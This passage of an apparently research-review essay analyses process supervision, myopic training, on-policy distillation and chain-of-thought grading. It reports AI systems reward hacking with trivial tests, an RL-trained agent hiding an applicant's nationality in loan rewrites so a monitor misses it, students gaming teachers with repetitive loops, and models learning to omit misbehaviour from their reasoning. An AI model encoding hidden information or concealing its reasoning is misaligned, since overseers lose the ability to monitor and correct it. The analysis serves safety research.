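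Correcting the student afterwards has had mixed results. In *Imprinting*, training on preferences between safer and less safe responses raised harm avoidance from 31 to 39 per cent in a Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher. A student of the unmodified teacher reached 52 per cent after the same training. Fine-tuning on examples of safe responses reduced the first student's harm avoidance to about 3 per cent. Askin and colleagues had better results with their misaligned models. Aligned examples from almost any one combination of subject and task restored good behaviour, as did an aligned teacher.

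## Process rewards that come from outcomes or from outcome-trained judges

Filtering and rewriting act on text a teacher has already produced. Many students instead write their own text and learn from a score on each step. Researchers usually call this process supervision, but how much of the safety argument applies to such a student depends on where its scores come from.

### Step scores computed from final answers

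*Math-Shepherd* (2024), an early method that later work still cites, scores a step without anyone reading it. The developer cuts off a solution after the step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many of the finished solutions reach the right answer. Yang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, use the same idea. With $N$ continuations, the estimated chance of success after step $m$ is

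$$\hat S_m = \frac{\text{number of continuations that reach the right answer}}{N},$$

and the reward for the step is the change it makes, $\hat S_m - \hat S_{m-1}$.

The problem about Tyrion's face masks shows what this measures. Suppose a solution begins, correctly, by working out that he uses six masks a day, and a model then finishes it eight times from each of the following points. (The figures are invented.)

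| Latest step | Right answers | Score | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He uses 6 masks a day" | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Next step: "There are 2 days in a day" | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | No |
| Alternative next step: "In two days he goes out 6 times" | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | Yes |

The nonsensical step gets the highest score because it introduces a 2, which the model then multiplies by. The true statement about going out six times scores lower because it makes the model more likely to multiply six by six. The scores are reasonable estimates of the expected outcome, because this model is more likely to answer 12 after the nonsense. But a supervisor would rank the steps differently. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that a step can lead to a right answer without being right itself.

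The scores are also noisy. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.15, so the gap between 0.75 and 0.63 could easily be due to chance.

Adding up the step rewards makes their source plain. In *Beyond Imitation*, the estimate starts at zero, and for the last step the researchers use the actual result. Everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\hat S_m-\hat S_{m-1}\right)=\hat S_M-\hat S_0=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

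A model trained to maximise this sum has exactly the same goal as one trained on the final answer. The feedback merely arrives in instalments. (Yang, Wan and their co-authors don't train on these rewards directly. They use them to decide which of a teacher's grades to ignore.)

Myopic optimisation, which trains each step only on its own score, doesn't help when that score comes from outcomes. In MONA's Python task, careful tests and trivial tests were each worth 0.1 to a myopically trained model. Suppose the developer adds an approval score equal to the share of tests that the model's sampled programs pass. If the programs pass 70 per cent of the careful tests and all of the trivial ones, the careful tests are now worth 0.8 and the trivial ones 1.1. Those are the values under ordinary reinforcement learning, so training again favours trivial tests.

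The problem continues after the first round if the developer keeps sampling from the latest version of the model, because each round improves on the previous policy. This is policy iteration, a standard way to find the policy with the highest long-run reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA's rule against looking at what an action led to therefore excludes *Math-Shepherd*.

### A judge that learned to check steps from final answers

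An outcome-trained judge can score steps by their validity instead of their outcomes. In *Inducing Process Supervision*, the judge writes out its reasoning about a solution, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct, but training rewards only that final verdict.

In one example, a solution gives zero raised to a very large power as 1, because any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. A small Qwen model detected that the solution had applied the rule backwards and rejected the answer.

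The paper uses ProcessBench to test whether training on verdicts improves this skill. In ProcessBench, a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Scores are F1 out of 100, which balances performance on faulty and correct solutions.

| Judge | Training signal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Labels from sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd* | 28.9 |
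| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with *AutoPSV* | 197,000 solutions marked right or wrong | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No further training | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with the new method | 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong | 85.2 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because they use the same model before and after training. The table doesn't show that training a judge on final answers works better than training it on human labels, because the judge trained on human labels uses an older model and outputs a score without first reasoning in writing.

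The paper also works out when this kind of transfer should happen. Let $D$ be whether the solution is correct, $Y$ the correctness of each step, $R$ what the judge can tell before it starts thinking, and $Z$ the thoughts it writes. The information that the thoughts contain about the steps satisfies

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict before any thinking. The second is the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate $P_e$, and the third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even if we knew which steps were correct. Suppose the first term is 0.9 bits, the judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time (0.47 bits), and the third term is 0.1 bits. The thoughts must then contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. If the third term were 0.5 bits, the bound would be negative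 and so would not guarantee that the thoughts contain any information about the steps.

In mathematics the third term is usually small, since a solution whose steps are all valid nearly always has the right answer. In longer tasks, an AI agent can fail after a sensible action or succeed after a poor one. On a test of finding an agent's first mistake, the average accuracy of three Qwen judges rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, compared with the rise of almost 25 points on ProcessBench.

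For the safety argument, such a judge has one advantage over a count of successful continuations: it labels a step by whether it seems valid, not by how often it leads to a right answer. But the judge reads the whole solution before labeling any step, so later steps can influence the label even if the developer freezes the judge. To rule this out, the developer would have to show the judge only the text up to the step in question. The bound also shows only that the judge learns about whatever makes a solution count as correct. If the developer marks solutions with a checker that some exploits pass, the judge's training favors treating those exploits as valid steps. And if the developer keeps retraining the judge on the student's results, the consequences of the student's steps also influence the labels through the judge's training, much as consequences fed back into training in Kenton and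 colleagues' recommender system.

### Process scores that divide up an outcome reward

A more recent approach bases credit on the outcome and uses process information only to divide up that credit. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called TASPO, which modifies GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that gives every part of an attempt the same advantage.

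Under TASPO, several attempts at the same task run first. A language model extracts advice from the successful ones, such as which object the agent must pick up before which other step, and checks whether the advice fits each attempt. The model in training then calculates how probable it finds each of its actions with and without the advice. An action that becomes more probable with the advice counts as better supported. If attempt $i$ has advantage $A_i$, its action at turn $t$ receives

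$$\tilde A_{it}=A_i\,w_{it},$$

where the weights $w_{it}$ are positive, stay within a fixed distance of 1, and average 1 over the attempt.

In a successful attempt with an advantage of 1.73, four actions with weights of 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8 receive about 2.08, 1.90, 1.56 and 1.38, which still average 1.73. The process signal can't turn a reward into a penalty, so even the least supported action is reinforced at 80 per cent of the usual strength. In a failed attempt, every action is discouraged, but the sensible ones less so.

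The process signal would therefore not penalize a multi-step hack. If an agent writes ten trivial tests and then passes them, the test-writing step receives positive credit because of what came later, however poorly supported that step is. The advice may also include the hack, since it comes from successful attempts.

Across three sets of tasks and three small Qwen models, TASPO beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 10.6 points. Training on a process signal alone did badly. With Qwen2.5-3B, the success rates on simulated household tasks and the accuracy on search questions were:

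| Training | Household tasks | Search questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 31.7% |
| Process signal alone | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Final results alone (GRPO) | 74.2% | 36.4% |
| TASPO | 86.3% | 43.4% |

These results give developers a practical reason to combine the two kinds of supervision. They are weaker evidence about approval from a capable supervisor, because the process signal here came from the same small model's preferences after it read some extra material.

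### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues' ranking helps to place such methods. It lists six ways for a supervisor to arrive at an approval score, roughly from safest to least safe. Further down the list, the score depends more on what happens when someone carries out the plan.

| Source of approval | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's own plan | The supervisor imagines finishing the task personally and approves steps that would help | Steps that only a more capable agent could follow up get no credit |
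| The supervisor's forecast | The supervisor predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | The supervisor may misjudge the step, or miss a benefit that nobody can explain |
| A stronger forecaster | The supervisor delegates the prediction, for example to a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without mentioning that a hack will produce it |
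| The supervisor's simulated result | The supervisor finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment and uses the reward earned | The agent can nudge the supervisor into completing a hack unawares |
| The agent's simulated result | The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Training favours any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent's real result | The supervisor lets the task run to its end and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | All the hacks that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach |

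Farquhar and colleagues expect the supervisor's forecast to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than devising one and carrying it out. Their main experiments used this kind of approval. They present the list as illustrative and leave others to measure how safety and ability vary along it in realistic tasks.

*Math-Shepherd*'s scores are the same kind of signal as the agent's simulated result. A simulator normally offers some protection because it leaves out parts of the real world, and training can't reward a hack that relies on the missing parts. With a written maths problem, even this protection is absent, because the continuation is the real task and leaves nothing out.

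The judge from *Inducing Process Supervision* reads the whole attempt before scoring a step, so its labels can depend on what the step led to. It would be closer to a stronger forecaster if it saw only the text up to that step. TASPO doesn't fit the ranking well because it leaves later rewards in the objective, but its effect on incentives places it near the bottom.

### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested one of these distinctions. In their loan task, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrites an invented application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application after seeing only the rewritten version. A frozen copy of Gemini monitors the rewrite and deducts points for any mention of nationality, even an indirect one.

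The researchers built the data to reward cheating. The "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but it matched whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses only 70 per cent of the time. An agent that really ignored nationality could be right about 70 per cent of the time.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent beat that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. Its rewrites carried the forbidden information in a form that the monitor missed. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, and the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as an honest agent could, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

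They then kept the myopic training and changed only the approval score for the rewrite. In one version, a language model standing in for a human supervisor rated the rewrite itself, and the agent remained honest. In the other, a frozen model read the rewrite and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval score. The hack then returned, and nationality again affected the decisions.

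Suppose, for illustration, that the frozen model decides correctly 70 per cent of the time after an honest rewrite and 85 per cent after one with hidden information. A rater that checks for mentions of nationality finds none and gives both rewrites full marks. Approval based on the frozen model's decisions scores the dishonest rewrite 0.15 higher, even though nobody asked for hidden information and later steps don't affect the agent's reward.

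Freezing the decision-maker removed the danger that the agent would develop a private code with its later self, but the agent could still learn what sways a fixed model. In a related analysis, Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning first discovered a hack that needed little coordination between the two steps and later replaced it with a better one that needed more.

The experiment is small, with an artificial incentive and only two steps per attempt, but it isolates the source of approval better than a comparison of whole training methods would. It also counts against a compromise in which a developer keeps the optimisation myopic but has another model test each proposal to see how it turns out.

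### What a teacher's probabilities reward

On-policy distillation is harder to classify. The teacher scores each token the student generates by the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. On average, this score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which is measured from student to teacher. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* splits the objective into a reward equal to the teacher's log probability for the token and a bonus that keeps the student's choices varied.

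The procedure looks a lot like MONA. The teacher grades each token before the answer's outcome is known, and the usual update credits the token with that grade alone.

But if outcome training shaped the teacher, the grade contains a forecast of the outcome. The ideal reward-trained policy $\pi_T$ makes this precise. Let $M(c)$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the original model $\pi_0$ might complete a partial text $c$, where $r$ is the reward for the finished answer. Adding up the formula for $\pi_T$ over those completions gives $\pi_T(c)=\pi_0(c)M(c)/Z$. Let $c_t$ be the text so far and $y_t$ the next token. Dividing the value for the text with the next token by the value for the text without it gives

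$$\log\pi_T(y_t\mid c_t)=\log\pi_0(y_t\mid c_t)+\log\frac{M(c_t,y_t)}{M(c_t)}.$$

The teacher's log-probability for a token is thus the original model's log-probability for that token plus the change in the log-probability of a high reward. This change closely resembles the step reward $\hat S_m-\hat S_{m-1}$ in *Beyond Imitation*, except that it compares log-probabilities before and after each token.

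For example, suppose the reward for passing is 1 and $\beta=0.25$. If the chance of passing from a given point is $p$, then $M=1+53.6p$. Suppose the chance is now 20 per cent, one token would raise it to 30 per cent, and another would lower it to 10. The teacher makes the first token about 1.46 times as likely as the original model did and the second about 0.54 times as likely. A student that starts as a copy of the original model will initially receive grades of about +0.38 and −0.61 for these tokens. The first token gets the same grade whether it begins a sound argument or an exploit, as long as it raises the chance of passing by the same amount.

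An outcome-trained teacher is therefore best described as a stronger forecaster. It never observes what the student's tokens lead to, so it is safer than sampled continuations. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that a supervisor who delegates forecasts may approve an action without knowing why it is expected to do well. In their example, traders in a prediction market notice the nationality hidden in a loan rewrite and correctly predict a high reward, and the supervisor approves the rewrite without knowing the reason for their prediction. Similarly, a developer can reward an exploit without knowing why the teacher learned to favour it, and the teacher's token probabilities come with even less explanation than a market price.

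This placement assumes that the teacher stays fixed. When developers train a teacher on completions of the student's unfinished reasoning, or choose which grades to use based on a checker's verdict on the student's answer, the student's results again affect its training.

Real teachers are also much less orderly than the formula implies. In one problem from *Beyond Imitation*, about a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 8, the student found the right answer early, then switched to a different triangle, and finally recovered. The researchers compared each passage's effect on the estimated chance of success with its average divergence from the teacher (lower means closer agreement).

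| Passage | Change in the chance of success | Divergence from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer | +0.125 | 0.114 |
| Considers the wrong triangle | −0.125 | 0.049 |
| Returns to the right triangle | +0.625 | 0.075 |

The teacher agreed most with the passage after which results got worse. Two of the changes are small enough that one continuation out of eight could account for them, and the researchers chose the example to illustrate a mismatch. Still, the example shows that a teacher's grade for a step can differ from both a reader's opinion of the step and the step's effect on the result.

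### Agreement without sense

In some striking failures of on-policy distillation reported in 2026, the teacher assigns high probability to nonsense that the student generates. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced unusually long answers to loops, in which the student repeats the same text. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times in its answers to maths problems. On a fixed set of problems, the share of answers containing loops rose from 16.8 per cent before training to 48.4 per cent after.

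The grading fails on loops because the teacher scores each token given what the student has already written. After enough repetitions, another repetition is the most predictable continuation, so the teacher predicts it too. In controlled tests, sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When the researchers gave the teacher the beginnings of real loops, it continued them 93 per cent of the time. In one example, the median divergence per token was 0.0004, which would look like nearly perfect training to someone who checked only agreement.

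Yu and colleagues call this "student-induced teacher hacking", though it doesn't require a plan to manipulate the teacher. An objective that added up the divergence over the whole answer would favour loops, because a thousand ordinary tokens with a divergence of 0.1 each would total 100, while a thousand looping tokens would total only 0.4. But the update in their experiments credits each token only with its own grade, so it doesn't directly reward a student for starting a loop.

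At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. Some answers contained loops before training, and once the student is inside a loop, it already agrees with the teacher, so the grades provide almost no training signal to leave. This doesn't fully explain why loops became so much more common, which Yu and colleagues attribute to an interaction between the training and the teacher's dependence on the student's text. The failure happened under myopic updates. Removing the credit for later rewards does not make a judge reliable in situations that it would rarely have produced itself.

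*Gains and Collapse* found a more extreme case. A small Qwen3-1.7B student learned from Qwen3-4B, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

| | Accuracy | Answers that hit the limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training loss looked normal, and by the end the student was far better at distinguishing answers the teacher favoured from those it didn't. The student had learned what the teacher rewarded, but the teacher hardly ever wrote such text itself, so a developer who inspected only the teacher's answers would have had no warning.

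The same paper used two other teachers taken straight from reinforcement learning, and their students did not collapse, so the collapse should not be blamed on the teacher's outcome training. With one of these teachers, JustRL, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent without severe repetition. Those students also started from the same model as their teachers, so we can't tell from this comparison whether they avoided collapse because of the kind of teacher or because they matched their teachers more closely.

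For the healthy students, training mostly made existing solutions more common. Given enough attempts, the original student could already solve every problem that the trained students could. It solved 73 competition problems at least once in an extended set of attempts, and the trained students solved 65 and 63 of those. If training affects bad habits in the same way, a hack that a student writes once in a thousand attempts could become frequent under a teacher that happens to favour it, even if the teacher never uses it.

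Fairly simple measures help with both problems. Leaving answers that hit the length limit out of training improved the collapsed student's average accuracy by about three points, and some ordinary fine-tuning beforehand also helped prevent the collapse. Yu and colleagues concentrated training on the places where student and teacher disagree most. They also capped the largest penalties and directly taught the student tokens that the teacher preferred but the student almost never wrote. In their hardest setting, accuracy rose from 6.9 per cent with the standard method to 20.2 per cent, and the average answer shrank from 22,395 to 7,294 tokens. These fixes address long, repetitive answers, which are easy to spot. They wouldn't necessarily catch a student that had led its teacher to approve something that looked sensible.

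### Whether scoring the reasoning teaches concealment

Some safety researchers have an objection that applies even if the step scores are perfect. Reasoning models write a *chain of thought* before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If a supervisor scores the steps of this reasoning, training may teach the model to leave evidence of misbehaviour out of it.

Developers rely heavily on this kind of monitoring. According to *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, agents found hacks that were more complex and harder to detect as reinforcement learning scaled up, and the only general remedy had been for people to look for them by hand. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* calls direct grading of the reasoning one of the clearest risks to monitoring. Rewarding reasoning that looks well behaved could lead a model to misbehave without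 mentioning it in its reasoning, and OpenAI says its earlier research has shown this can happen.

Penalizing reasoning that mentions a hack can create pressure to hide the hack. Suppose an honest solution earns 0.6 on average, a hack earns 1, and a grader deducts 0.7 when the reasoning mentions the hack. Hacking openly then earns 0.3, which is less than an honest solution earns, as intended. But hacking without mentioning it still earns 1, so the highest-reward option is one the grader can't detect.

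Myopic training avoids part of the problem. If the developer treats the reasoning and the answer as separate steps and trains each only on its own score, a plan hidden in the reasoning earns no reward when the answer succeeds. Training may still make the reasoning less candid, because admitting to a hack lowers its score. Most outcome training, however, treats the reasoning and the answer as a single step with one reward, and so still rewards concealment within that step.

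The loan experiment partly supports this reply. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't combine a monitor's penalty with full-horizon reinforcement learning unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. But in one run they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent gained points for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. The researchers think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that myopic training stops a model from benefiting from hidden information, but weak evidence that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding.

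Accidents at large developers provide some evidence about ordinary training. OpenAI discovered that graders had received the chain of thought in some reinforcement learning runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with this analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar mistake at Anthropic, where a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

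Limited grading of chains of thought may therefore do little visible damage. But these accidents weren't designed to put strong pressure on the reasoning, and OpenAI still expects monitorability to decline if the pressure is strong enough. Its policy remains to avoid grading chains of thought. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the reinforcement learning guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 recommend that automated graders not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

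This is nearly the opposite of what the same company's researchers recommended in 2023, when *Let's Verify Step by Step* praised process supervision for directly rewarding an aligned chain of thought. The two recommendations conflict only if the scored steps are the model's private reasoning. One proposal is to let the model think out of the graders' sight before each step, then submit a proposed step for approval. Myopic training would address multi-step hacks, and a monitor with no influence on the reward would check the private reasoning for plans to deceive the supervisor within a step.

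On-policy distillation doesn't separate the two in this way, because it normally uses the teacher's probabilities to grade the reasoning as well as the rest of the output. The grade depends on whether the reasoning resembles the teacher's, not on whether it looks innocent. A candid teacher might therefore keep a student candid, but a teacher that had learned to omit things would reward the student for omitting them too.

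Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes OpenAI's tests of whether models can alter their chain of thought on instruction. For reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. At the highest reasoning settings, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. The tests measure models' ability to control their reasoning and don't identify where that ability comes from, but hiding the chain of thought from graders helps a supervisor only if the model does its reasoning there.
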